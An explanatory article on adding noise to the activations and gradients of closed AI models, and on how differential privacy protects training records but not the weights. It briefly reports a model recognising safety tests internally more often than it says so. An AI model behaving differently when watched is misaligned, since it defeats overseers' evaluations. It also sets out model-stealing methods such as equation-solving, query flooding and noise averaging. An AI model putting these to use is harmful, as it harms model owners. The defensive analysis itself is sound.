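# Adding noise to the activations and gradients of closed AI models: what differential privacy protects and what it leaves exposed

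## What is exposed, how noise is added and what differential privacy promises

A closed AI model is one whose weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training, never leave the developer's servers. Outsiders can only send text in and read the text that comes out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. The text reveals little about how the model reached its answer. The numbers the model computes while producing the answer are better evidence, but a developer that shares them may also be sharing a good part of the model.

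As a compromise, a developer could add random noise to the activations and gradients it exposes, or round them, in the hope of preventing theft while keeping them useful for research. The best-known theory of such noise is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 so that statisticians could publish facts about a dataset without revealing any one person's record. An AI developer also has records to protect, but it needs to keep the model itself secret as well.

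### From input to logits

Nearly every large language model is a transformer. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each token. Each layer reads these vectors, works out an update and adds it to what was already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An *activation* is the vector of numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input, and in most interpretability work that means a snapshot of the residual stream. After the last layer the model rescales the final vector, h, and multiplies it by a matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary:

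logits = W h

The *logits* are the model's raw scores for every possible next token, before a last step turns them into probabilities. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, W turns the 4,096 entries of h into 32,000 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. W alone holds about 131 million weights.

A researcher may also want two kinds of gradient. The *input gradient* gives the change in an output for a small change in each coordinate of the input or of an activation. The *parameter gradient* gives the change in the loss, the model's error on some piece of text, for a small change in each weight, so it has one entry per weight.

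*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by depth. Its grey-box level includes logits and a limited view of inner activations. Its white-box level adds gradients, full activations and the ability to alter the model's internal states. Neither level requires the developer to hand over the weights. The researcher can send an input and name a layer, and the developer's servers do the computing and return only the resulting vector. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) calls the most flexible version of this kind of remote access "de facto" white-box access.

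They also give a good example of how the vector could help an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. If the auditor has only text, finding no pandering in a set of conversations is weak evidence that the model doesn't pander. With activations, the auditor can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, to detect whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no probe can distinguish the two, that is stronger evidence that the model will treat both users alike. A more pressing case is a model that behaves well because it recognises a safety test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of its own Mythos Preview model, which found awareness of being tested in the model's internals at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%.

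### Who has proposed opening the model, and with what safeguards

In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) suggested that developers let outsiders run interpretability analyses through a cloud interface, and wondered whether they should see individual neurons or only the activations of whole layers. His safeguards included query quotas and deeper access for approved researchers who agree not to disclose anything that would help someone recreate the model. Casper and colleagues add secure rooms on the developer's premises, non-disclosure agreements, and letting auditors write tests against a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Charnock and colleagues list audit trails, accounts that expire automatically, and secure enclaves (protected hardware that computes on data its operator cannot read).

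All of these control who sees the numbers, where, and how many of them, without changing the numbers themselves. The same is true of the proposal Apollo Research wrote with the auditing institute AVERI. Apollo wants evaluators to get intermediate activations by default wherever they have reason to suspect that a model is hiding something. It expects isolated environments to protect the developer, but leaves the details for later.

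In the autumn of 2026, practice has moved towards controlling evaluators' access through secure premises and contracts. In September GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended placing independent evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access. In October Anthropic gave the evaluator METR roughly that kind of access, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors and described a secure on-site environment for them. One of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse model internals under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive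 than the employee-level access that Sam Altman had said he would grant.

A company that lets only six people use its model, in a locked room, has little need to add noise. Noise would matter for the university groups and small laboratories that will only ever reach the model over the internet. The risk of giving them each level of access is still unsettled, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open research question how the forms of access between black-box and white-box affect the danger of theft or duplication.

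### Four secrets

The standard attack on training records is membership inference, which *Privacy in Deep Learning* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020) traces to Shokri and colleagues. The attacker trains "shadow" models on their own data, learns how a model's confidence differs between records in its training data and other records, and then looks for the same difference in the target model. If a hospital trained the target on its patients' records, the attacker can find out that a particular person was one of those patients without learning any of the model's weights.

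Activations can reveal private prompts when they come from somebody else's text, such as a customer's conversation or the hidden instructions a developer places in front of it. Researchers who send their own text already know what it says. Mireshghallah and colleagues describe an attack on networks split between several parties, in which one malicious party recovers whatever input another has fed in. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. Both models began as copies of the target, so an outsider could not build this exact tool for a closed model, but the activation still contains the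 information.

In *parameter extraction*, the attacker recovers the weights, or an equivalent set, from answers to queries. Mireshghallah and colleagues describe an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that treats each query and its answer as an equation and solves for the unknown parameters. In the easiest case, where a model scores an input as w·x + b with d weights in w, d + 1 well-chosen queries with exact answers determine all the parameters. The attacker neither needs nor learns any training records this way, but may later extract some from the stolen network, because networks memorise parts of their data. Some leaks reveal only part of the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities can reveal the width of a model's hidden layers. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights is probably safe to share, while products of weights and activations may let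 an outsider reconstruct the model.

A rival can copy a model's capabilities through *distillation*, which means collecting many of the model's answers and training a second model to imitate them. The copy can have a different design and weights that don't resemble the original's, and still do much of the same work. Distillation needs only plain text, so adding noise to activations can't prevent it through the ordinary product. The noise can at most keep the research interface from making distillation easier.

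### Noise on a copy, noise in the model, and rounding

Suppose a researcher asks for the activation h at layer 20. The developer can add random noise z to a copy of h and send the researcher h + z, while the model continues its computation with the original h. The noise makes the released copy less accurate but does not change the model's answer.

Alternatively, the developer can add the noise during the forward pass, replacing h with h + z before the later layers run. Every later activation and the final text then depend on z, so the researcher is studying a slightly damaged model. A small disturbance at layer 20 may shrink or grow by the last layer. Results about one operation do not apply to the other, even when papers use the term "noisy activations" for both.

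Some methods combine these approaches. *PSA* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses steering vectors, which are averaged differences between activations. Adding one to a model's residual stream pushes the model toward some behaviour. *PSA* draws noise once, adds it to the finished vector, and then adds that noisy vector at every token during the forward pass. The noise is meant to protect the examples used to compute the average, not the model.

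Rounding, or *quantization*, is deterministic, so an output of 0.73 becomes 0.7 every time. A developer can round what it releases or store the model's weights at lower precision. These methods have little in common, because rounding the weights creates a different model, whose exact outputs the developer still releases.

When the noise is random, it also matters whether the developer draws fresh noise for each query. If so, a researcher who repeats one query k times and averages the answers shrinks the noise by a factor of √k, so a hundred repeats leave a tenth of it. *Prompt-dependent noise* prevents this because the developer computes the noise z from the prompt and a secret key, so the same prompt always gets the same noise. But different prompts still get different noise, so someone who fits one set of weights to thousands of answers still averages the noise across prompts.

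### What differential privacy guarantees

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give the definition in its general form. Let M be a randomized procedure that takes a dataset and publishes something. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

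Under the usual *neighbouring relation*, two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record, which is either missing from one of them or replaced by another record. When ε is small, a differentially private procedure would produce a given output with nearly the same probability from either dataset, so someone who sees the output can learn very little about which one was used. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by about 10%. At ε = 1 they can differ by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 10 by a factor of about 22,000, which gives little protection. The δ allows for rare failures and has to be very small, because a procedure that published one of n records in full, chosen at random, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

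The inequality holds whatever else the attacker knows and however much computing power the attacker has. Balle and Wang state it for any kind of input and any symmetric neighbouring relation, so it doesn't have to be about people or records. The choice of relation determines what the noise hides. For example, if neighbouring datasets differ in one record, the guarantee applies to one record.

To decide how much noise to add, the developer needs the *sensitivity* Δ, the most that the quantity f can change between neighbours. For vectors this means ordinary Euclidean distance. The *Gaussian mechanism* then publishes f(x) plus normally distributed noise, independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation

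σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Suppose a developer wants to publish how many documents in its training set contain a phone number, and the true count is 4,210. Adding or removing one document changes the count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives σ ≈ 9.7, and the developer might publish 4,203. That error is too small to matter to anyone using the figure, but if the true count were 12, noise of the same size would hide it. The theory works best for averages over many records. For a mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 1, replacing one value changes the result by at most 0.001, so σ shrinks proportionally, to about 0.0097.

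The formula comes with a condition that people often drop: the textbook proof covers only ε below 1. Balle and Wang show that the limit is real. For large ε and any δ of practical interest, Gaussian noise has to be at least Δ/√(2ε), whereas the formula's noise falls faster, as 1/ε, and must eventually drop below that floor. They also derive an exact condition that works for every ε. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the mechanism is private if and only if

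Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

Putting ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001 into the textbook formula gives σ ≈ 0.48Δ, but by the exact condition this noise only achieves a δ of about 0.000023, more than double the intended value. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) calls this use of the formula a "long-time misuse" in the literature. It isn't always harmful. Goel and colleagues state the formula for every ε above 0, but they work near ε = 2, where the noise is still sufficient by the exact condition. But anyone who wants activations to stay useful will be tempted by large values of ε, where the exact condition is the one to use. In Balle and Wang's experiments, using it also reduced the noise variance by at least a third.

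### Repeated releases, later processing and groups

Suppose the developer publishes the phone-number count four times, with fresh noise each time. The simplest *composition* rule adds up the parameters, which gives ε = 2 and δ = 0.00004. This overstates the privacy loss for Gaussian noise, because averaging the four releases is equivalent to a single release with half the noise, which corresponds to an ε of about 1. Mireshghallah and colleagues mention tighter accounting rules that reduce this kind of overestimate. Under any of these rules, the total keeps rising with each fresh answer, so a research interface that answers questions indefinitely with the same noise on each has no finite guarantee.

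*Post-processing* a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't go back to the data. That is why Goel and colleagues can answer unlimited queries with one noisy steering vector, and why repeating a query causes no further privacy loss under prompt-dependent noise, since the second answer is a copy of the first. The developer can also round a noisy value without weakening the guarantee. But if the developer rounds exact counts to the nearest ten without adding noise, 94 always becomes 90 and 95 always becomes 100. Those two counts can come from neighbouring datasets, and an output of 100 then has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. The inequality holds only with δ = 1, which is no guarantee.

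Post-processing includes denoising. Balle and Wang use the publicly known distribution of the noise to recover more accurate values. If the true values follow a normal distribution with variance w² around zero, multiplying each noisy value by w²/(w² + σ²) also multiplies the expected squared error by that factor, so the error halves when signal and noise are equally strong. This doesn't weaken the protection of training records, because the guarantee already covers post-processing. But a developer that chose its noise by rough judgment should expect both honest researchers and thieves to remove some of it.

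The guarantee weakens when it covers several records at once. Suppose one person wrote ten of the documents behind the count. Removing them one at a time passes through ten pairs of neighbours, and applying the inequality at each step gives a *group privacy* guarantee with ε = 5. The factor e^ε rises from 1.6 to 148, and the allowance δ grows to about 0.0023. For a thousand documents the bound is meaningless. This is by design, because the purpose is to publish a total that depends on all the documents together.

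### Noise during training

The sensitivity of a count is obvious, but Mireshghallah and colleagues note that the sensitivity of a deep network, or even of a few of its layers, can be hard to find. Developers usually impose a limit by clipping, which means shrinking any vector longer than some length C down to that length. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, trains a whole network this way. *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation* (2024) describes the steps. In each round, the developer draws a random sample of training examples, computes the parameter gradient for each example separately, and clips each gradient to length C. The developer then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation proportional to C, and uses the result to adjust the weights. (Many versions divide by the sample size to get a noisy average.)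 No single example can move the sum by more than C, and composition over all the rounds gives an ε for the full training run. The noise reduces the model's accuracy. Goel and colleagues observe that the noise grows with the size of the model, which makes the method hard to use on networks with billions of weights.

Researchers test such guarantees by planting canaries, artificial records designed to be as easy to detect as possible, and measuring how well an attacker can detect them. *Beyond Membership* (2025) recounts that Jayaraman and Evans measured far less leakage in 2019 than the theoretical limit. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker more access and used worst-case canaries, and the measured leakage reached the limit. The limit already applied to an attacker that strong. According to *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), the main analysis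 of DP-SGD covers an attacker who can watch the updates during training and even insert a gradient of their choosing. The finished weights are ordinary exact numbers, and the developer can publish all of them without weakening the guarantee for the training records.

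## Why protecting training records does not protect the weights

If a developer can publish every weight of a model without weakening its differential privacy guarantee, the guarantee does nothing to keep the weights secret. The argument runs as follows:

1. Differential privacy limits what an output reveals about any one training record.
2. The weights depend on all the records together, and a training method can keep their dependence on each single record very small.
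3. An output can therefore reveal all the weights while revealing almost nothing about any one record.

As an example of the first step, suppose one training document contains a four-digit code, which an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing blindly. If the developer trained the model with ε = 2 and δ = 0, the attacker's chance of naming the code in one guess is at most e² in 10,000, or about 0.07%, according to a bound that Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) derive in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*. This limit holds however many questions the attacker asks the model first, and even if the attacker has a full copy of the weights.

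A single training record could have very little effect on VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that Google trained with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that training took 100,000 updates, each of which averaged the gradients of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. With gradients clipped to length C, one sequence could move an average by at most about two millionths of C. The added noise masked even that, but whatever hundreds of thousands of sequences had in common still affected the weights.

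In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. Differential privacy is designed to permit learning what many records share. A medical study that links smoking to cancer may raise the insurance premiums of every smoker, including those who never took part, and this is not a privacy breach under its definition. The abilities a rival wants from a language model, such as grammar, arithmetic and programming, also draw on patterns that occur in many sequences, so the guarantee does not cover them.

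### Private models with weights that anyone can recover

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used equation-solving to recover a logistic regression model they had trained on Amazon's cloud service. It took them 650 queries and 70 seconds. They considered whether differential privacy would prevent such attacks and concluded that it "is not defined to do so".

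One counterexample is a learning algorithm that ignores its training data and sets every parameter to zero. The data never affect the result, so the algorithm is differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest guarantee possible. A logistic regression model answers a query x with 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), which here is always 0.5. An attacker can convert each 0.5 into the equation w·x + b = 0 and, if x has d features, use d + 1 well-chosen queries to prove that all the parameters are zero.

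The same problem arises when the weights are a real secret rather than a row of zeros. If the developer draws them at random, without looking at the data, and tells nobody what they are, the guarantee is still ε = 0 and the same d + 1 queries reveal them.

Neither model is useful, so DP-SGD is the more important example. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues designed it in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) to protect records from an attacker with full knowledge of the training method and "access to the model's parameters". They had in mind models installed on millions of phones, where a company has to assume that somebody will inspect the weights. They also allowed for an attacker who controls all the training data except the protected record.

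DP-SGD's privacy guarantee for training records extends to the finished weights through post-processing, because, as *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains, the gradient in each round is already private when the developer uses it to update the weights. Google relied on this when it released VaultGemma's weights publicly, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also gave the model 50-token openings from about a million training samples and found no case where it reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately.

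Suppose a developer trains a model this way, keeps the weights private and opens a research interface. The activations, logits and gradients for a researcher's own text depend only on that text and the weights, so they also count as post-processing. The developer could return all of them without noise, for unlimited queries, and the guarantee for the training records would be just as strong. But a dishonest researcher could use those exact values to solve for weights.

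If the developer trained the model without differential privacy, the interface would need to add noise in proportion to the largest change that one training record could make to an activation. That change is hard to bound tightly, and Abadi and colleagues warn that adding worst-case noise to a network's finished weights would ruin the model. A tight bound for activations, if someone found one, might be very small, because one document among billions rarely matters much. The noise would then also be small and would hardly hinder a thief. In either case, the developer would be setting the noise level by one record's influence on the activations, which has nothing to do with how hard the weights are to recover.

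### A guarantee for all the records at once

Extending the privacy guarantee from one record to the whole training set does not protect the weights, even though the records largely determine them. Group privacy allows this extension, but even when δ = 0 it multiplies ε by the number of records. VaultGemma's training set has 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences, so ε for the whole set would be about 25 billion. The definition would then allow an output to be e^25,000,000,000 times as likely under one dataset as under another, a bound too loose to provide any meaningful protection.

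When δ is above zero, the guarantee runs out much sooner. *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) gives the standard formula for a group of k:

ε_k = kε and δ_k = δ · (e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Once δ_k reaches 1 the inequality holds for any procedure whatsoever. With VaultGemma's values this happens at 13 sequences, or about 13,000 tokens.

Even under a more exact measure than this formula, protection weakens as the group grows. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) defines a number μ such that telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution centred on 0 from one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. For a group of k records, the number becomes kμ, and in general no better bound exists. A single Gaussian release with VaultGemma's ε and δ has μ ≈ 0.33. The attacker's greatest possible advantage, meaning the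 rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, is then 2Φ(kμ/2) − 1.

| Sequences covered | ε | δ | Greatest advantage, for a single Gaussian release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000000011 | 13% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0000004 | 59% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | 90% |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 | 95% |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 | 97% |

The better accounting still allows near-certain detection at 13 sequences. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) uses another scale, on which the bound on privacy loss for a group of k records grows as k², and proves that Gaussian noise reaches this bound exactly. For δ = 0, Che and colleagues show that multiplying ε by k overstates how much a model can memorise from k copies of one record, but their exact limit also approaches 100% as k grows.

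Better mathematics could not prove a small ε for all the records together. Such an ε would mean that replacing the entire dataset hardly changed the model. The model would have to give nearly the same answers with nearly the same probabilities whether the developer trained it on English novels or Japanese patents. A model that has learned anything from its data can't meet that condition.

An algorithm that sets every weight to zero gives perfect differential privacy for the whole dataset, because its output doesn't depend on any training record. An attacker can still recover those weights, so even a perfect guarantee for the dataset would leave them unprotected. Tramèr and colleagues suggested applying differential privacy to the parameters themselves, but left open how that would work.

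### Hidden weights and exposed records

Hiding the weights doesn't protect the training records either. Abadi and colleagues mention an attack by Fredrikson and colleagues that recovered images from a facial recognition system using only its inputs and outputs. Che and colleagues cite work that extracted training text word for word from production language models using only prompts.

*Privacy Backdoors* (2024) considers an attacker who tampers with a pretrained model before a victim trains it further on private data. The attacker plants units in the network that capture training inputs in their weights. Later, with only query access to the finished model, the attacker uses model-stealing techniques to recover those weights, and the private inputs with them, in a few thousand queries. An attacker who wants the records may therefore need to steal only a tiny part of the model.

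Sometimes a model's parameters include its training data. Tramèr and colleagues found this with kernel logistic regression, which compares each new input with stored training points. Extracting such a model reveals a good deal about individual records, so a defence against extraction would protect both the weights and the records. For most networks, though, the developer has to defend the two separately.

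### Does noisy training make copying harder?

DP-SGD could still make a model harder to copy, as a side effect of changing it. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis, 2026) reports this effect in an experiment on models that run on or near devices such as sensors and phones.

Trieu and colleagues trained the target, a small neural network called LeNet, to detect a fault symptom in series of car sensor readings, with 3,601 series for training and 1,320 for testing. They varied the noise multiplier σ, the size of the training noise relative to the clipping length, from 0.1 to 2.0. The simulated thief queried the target with 15% or 30% of the test series, plus an equal number of slightly altered copies, and saw only the class predicted for each. The thief then trained a second LeNet on these labels without privacy noise. Trieu and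 colleagues compared the two networks on the remaining test series and repeated everything with five random seeds. They took a larger gap between the accuracy of the target and that of the thief's network as a sign that the target was harder to extract.

By that measure, more noise made extraction easier. With 30% of the test series as queries, the gap narrowed from 9.7 percentage points at σ = 0.1 to 5.2 at σ = 0.5 and 2.4 at σ = 2.0, with a small rise to 6.2 along the way. The gap was widest at σ = 0.1, where ε was in the tens of thousands and there was practically no privacy. With 15% of the series as queries, the target's accuracy fell from about 72% to about 60% over the full range of noise, while the copy's fell only from about 57% to about 55%. The abstract nevertheless credits differential privacy with making the thief's data less effective. A later passage correctly states that differential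 privacy doesn't prevent extraction by itself.

The narrowing gap doesn't prove that noise helps thieves, either, because the noise mostly made the target worse. Without privacy noise, LeNet reached about 80% accuracy on this task. The task has two classes, so guessing gets about half the answers right, and a target with 60% accuracy can't be much more than 10 points ahead of even a worthless copy.

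Accuracy is also a poor measure of theft. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes it from fidelity, the agreement between copy and target, which can be high even when the target is inaccurate. If the target is right on 60% of inputs and the copy on 57%, they could agree on as many as 97% of inputs, including nearly all of the target's mistakes, or on as few as 17%. Trieu and colleagues measured accuracy against the true labels, so their results don't show how closely the copy matched the target.

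A fairer test would compare two targets of equal accuracy, one trained with privacy noise and one weakened in another way, such as by shorter training. If a thief used the same number of queries on each and the copy of the noisy target matched its original less often, the noise itself would be making the model harder to copy. Otherwise, the noise protects the model only by making it less accurate and so less worth stealing. The loss of accuracy can be large. VaultGemma scores 11% on the TriviaQA general-knowledge test, against 40% for Google's ordinary model of similar size, and Google compares its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

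Earlier evidence was mixed too. *ML-Doctor* (2021) tested DP-SGD against model stealing on four image datasets. DP-SGD made stealing less effective on STL10 and UTKFace, made no difference on Fashion-MNIST, and made stealing more effective on CelebA. *ML-Doctor* concluded that, overall, DP-SGD defends well against membership inference but not against the other attacks it tested.

### Conflicts with watermarks and other protections

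DP training can also interfere with the methods an owner would use to prove a theft. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, note that defences against extraction through queries can detect or slow an attack but can't prevent it. Owners therefore try to mark their models so they can recognise copies. Szyller and Asokan combined three such methods with DP-SGD at ε = 3, on three standard image datasets with ten classes each.

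A backdoor watermark fared worst. The owner trains the model to give chosen answers to 100 unusual images, then checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. Without DP-SGD, the marked models gave the chosen answer 97% to 99% of the time. With DP-SGD, the rate fell to 36%, 30% and 12%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. The guarantee is working as intended, because the watermark depends on the model memorising a few odd records, which clipping and noise are meant to prevent.

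*Radioactive data* withstood DP-SGD better. The owner imperceptibly changes a tenth of the training images and later tests whether a model's error differs between the changed images and the originals. DP-SGD reduced that difference on all three datasets, in one case from 0.284 to 0.091, but the difference stayed far above the 0.01 that Szyller and Asokan required for verification. The changed images all push the model in the same few directions, so the mark is a pattern across thousands of records, which differential privacy doesn't stop the model from learning.

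DP-SGD had no effect on *dataset inference*, a test for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's training data. However, Szyller and Asokan found that this test can wrongly flag models that other developers trained on different data of the same kind.

Szyller and Asokan looked for settings that would let the backdoor watermark and DP-SGD coexist but found no good compromise. Training on the watermark images without noise, and on everything else with DP-SGD, worked better. It restored the watermark to 97% and 99% on the two easier datasets and to 67% on the third, CIFAR10. They wondered whether the result still counts as private. It should for the ordinary training records, provided the watermark images are not private themselves, because an update that uses only the current weights and public images is another case of post-processing.

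Similar conflicts arise without differential privacy. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs altered to fool it, erased the radioactive-data mark in Szyller and Asokan's tests. *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) found that adversarial training may also make a model easier to extract, and that the stolen copy inherits some of the resistance.

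## Guarantees defined over the weights or the decision boundary

Tramèr and colleagues suggested a parameter-level guarantee, under which an attacker would not be able to use an answer to tell closely neighbouring sets of parameters apart. Defining this guarantee requires only a new neighbouring relation, but the amount of noise needed to achieve it is a problem.

### Differential privacy for weights

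Let θ be the list of all the weights, and let M(θ, x) be the noisy answer to a query x. The developer has to decide which weight vectors count as neighbours. One option is to follow the rule for records and let neighbours differ in a single weight, but that only hides each weight from someone who already knows all the others. A more useful rule makes θ and θ′ neighbours if the Euclidean distance between them is at most r. The guarantee then says that for all neighbours, all queries x and all sets E of answers,

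P[M(θ, x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(θ′, x) ∈ E] + δ

The sensitivity Δ becomes the most an exact answer can change when the weights move by r. This is easy to bound for the last layer of a language model, where logits = W h, because moving W by r changes the logits by at most r times the length of h. If h has 4,096 entries of typical size 1, its length is 64 and Δ = 64r. The bound is much harder to find for a deep network, since later layers can amplify a small change in an early weight.

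The cutoff at r is arbitrary, so another version lets the protection weaken gradually with distance:

P[M(θ, x) ∈ E] ≤ e^(ε·‖θ − θ′‖) · P[M(θ′, x) ∈ E]

Here ε is the privacy loss per unit of distance between weight vectors. At ε = 10, two models whose weights are 0.01 apart give any answer with probabilities within about 10% of each other. If the weights are a full unit apart, the probabilities can differ by a factor of 22,000. An attacker may therefore learn the approximate values of the weights but not their last digits.

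Every query uses up some of the privacy budget. With Gaussian noise, μ, which measures how easily an attacker can distinguish two neighbours, is at most Δ/σ for one answer and √k · Δ/σ for k answers. Suppose a model answers w·x, with x no longer than 1, and the developer picks r = 0.01 and σ = 0.1. The attacker's greatest possible advantage is 4% after one query, 38% after 100 and nearly 100% after 10,000. To keep it at 38% for a million queries, the developer would have to raise σ to 10, which would make the noise ten times as large as the exact answers if those are around 1.

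That much noise would protect the weights only to a precision of 0.01. A thief who knows every weight that closely may already have a working copy, because developers often store weights at reduced precision with little loss of quality. Stronger protection requires a larger r, and the noise grows in proportion to r.

### Randomizing answers near the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface where its answer switches from one label to another. An attacker who receives only labels learns most from queries close to it. A common method is a line search, which starts from two inputs with different labels and tests points between them until it has two that nearly touch but still get different labels. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, proposed a boundary differentially private layer that randomizes the answers to such queries. It handles a query to a two-class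 model as follows:

1. If it has randomized the answer to the same query before, it returns the stored answer.
2. Otherwise it shifts each feature up and down by a chosen distance and checks whether the label changes. If it never does, the layer returns the true label.
3. If the label does change, the query is in the sensitive zone. The layer returns the true label with probability 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε) and the wrong label otherwise, and stores the result.

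At ε = 0.01, the setting in the main experiments, a query returns the true label about 53.5% of the time. For any two queries in the zone, the guarantee keeps the odds that their true labels match within a factor of e^ε of 1 to 1, whatever noisy answers the attacker sees.

The guarantee covers only two answers at a time, so it doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the attacker cannot locate the boundary within the zone "no matter how many queries" they send. An attacker who suspects that some patch of the zone lies entirely on one side of the boundary can send 800 different queries from that patch. If the suspicion is right, the majority answer will be the correct label about 98% of the time. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never repeats a query.

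Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on a logistic regression and a small neural network for each of two datasets, one about poisonous mushrooms and one about incomes. They scaled features from −1 to 1 and set the zone to reach 1/8 from the boundary. The layer made copying harder, reducing the share of inputs on which copy and original agreed by up to 12%. After 20,000 queries, more than 80% of answers were still correct, except for logistic regression on incomes. The width of the zone mattered more than ε, since changing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered agreement by at most 4%.

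The effect was smaller on larger models. A later paper by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, tested image classifiers against an attack called ActiveThief. The layer lowered agreement by 1.5% when the thief sent random images, and by 2.7% to 4% when the thief looked for images near the boundary. The method also works only on labels, so it doesn't protect logits or activations. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop attacks that use probabilities, and that extending it to numeric outputs would need significant changes.

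### Flooding the layer with repeated queries

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, attacked the boundary layer by sending each query needed for equation-solving r times and averaging the answers before solving. Against a logistic regression on the mushroom data with the layer in place, the copy agreed with the original on 61% of inputs after 1,000 queries, 81% after 10,000 and 88% after 20,000. Agreement also ended at 88% on two other datasets.

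The published algorithm stores its answers, which should defeat attacks that repeat exactly the same query. The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) accordingly says the attack shows that the layer fails without caching. But an attacker can get around a cache by changing each query slightly.

Li and colleagues argue that the noise can be averaged out because the privacy budget is constant, and they propose varying the budget unpredictably between groups of queries. But independent noise with an average of zero cancels out even if its size changes from query to query, so varying the budget only slows the averaging. They also state the usual guarantee, for datasets that differ in one record, although they want to protect the model's coefficients.

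*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an adaptive version of the attack, in which the attacker keeps doubling the number of repeats until the average is precise enough. On four datasets, the copies agreed with models behind the boundary layer on more than 80% of test inputs, nearly as often as with unprotected models.

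Their repair adds a monitor that compares each query and answer with the training data to estimate how much a user has learned. As the estimate approaches the owner's limit, each new answer gets a smaller ε and more noise. In one test on a spam filter, the owner wanted an alarm when a copy reached 60% agreement. The monitor raised the alarm after 17 repeats, when actual agreement was already 70%. An older warning system took 36 repeats, by which time agreement was 90%.

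With the repair, copies stayed between 50% and 60% accuracy under heavy attack, while the service's own accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96% depending on the settings. These numbers are less reassuring than they look because the early answers carry little noise. A thief who notices the noise rising can discard the later answers and keep the copy built from the early ones, but an honest customer who asks many questions has to put up with the noise. Yan and colleagues say the defence mainly slows the attack rather than eliminating it.

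### Measuring the risk of theft directly

The Model Privacy framework of Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) does without ε altogether. It measures a defence by how wrong the thief's copy will be. If f* is the true model and f̂ the copy built from n answers, the *privacy level* is

PL = min over attacks of max over models f* of E‖f̂ − f*‖²

The *utility loss* U is the average squared error in the answers an honest user receives. Wang and colleagues compare defences at equal U and count the one with the higher privacy level as better. Because the formula takes the maximum over models, it guarantees only that every attack does badly on some model in the class. A particular attack may still copy the developer's own model well.

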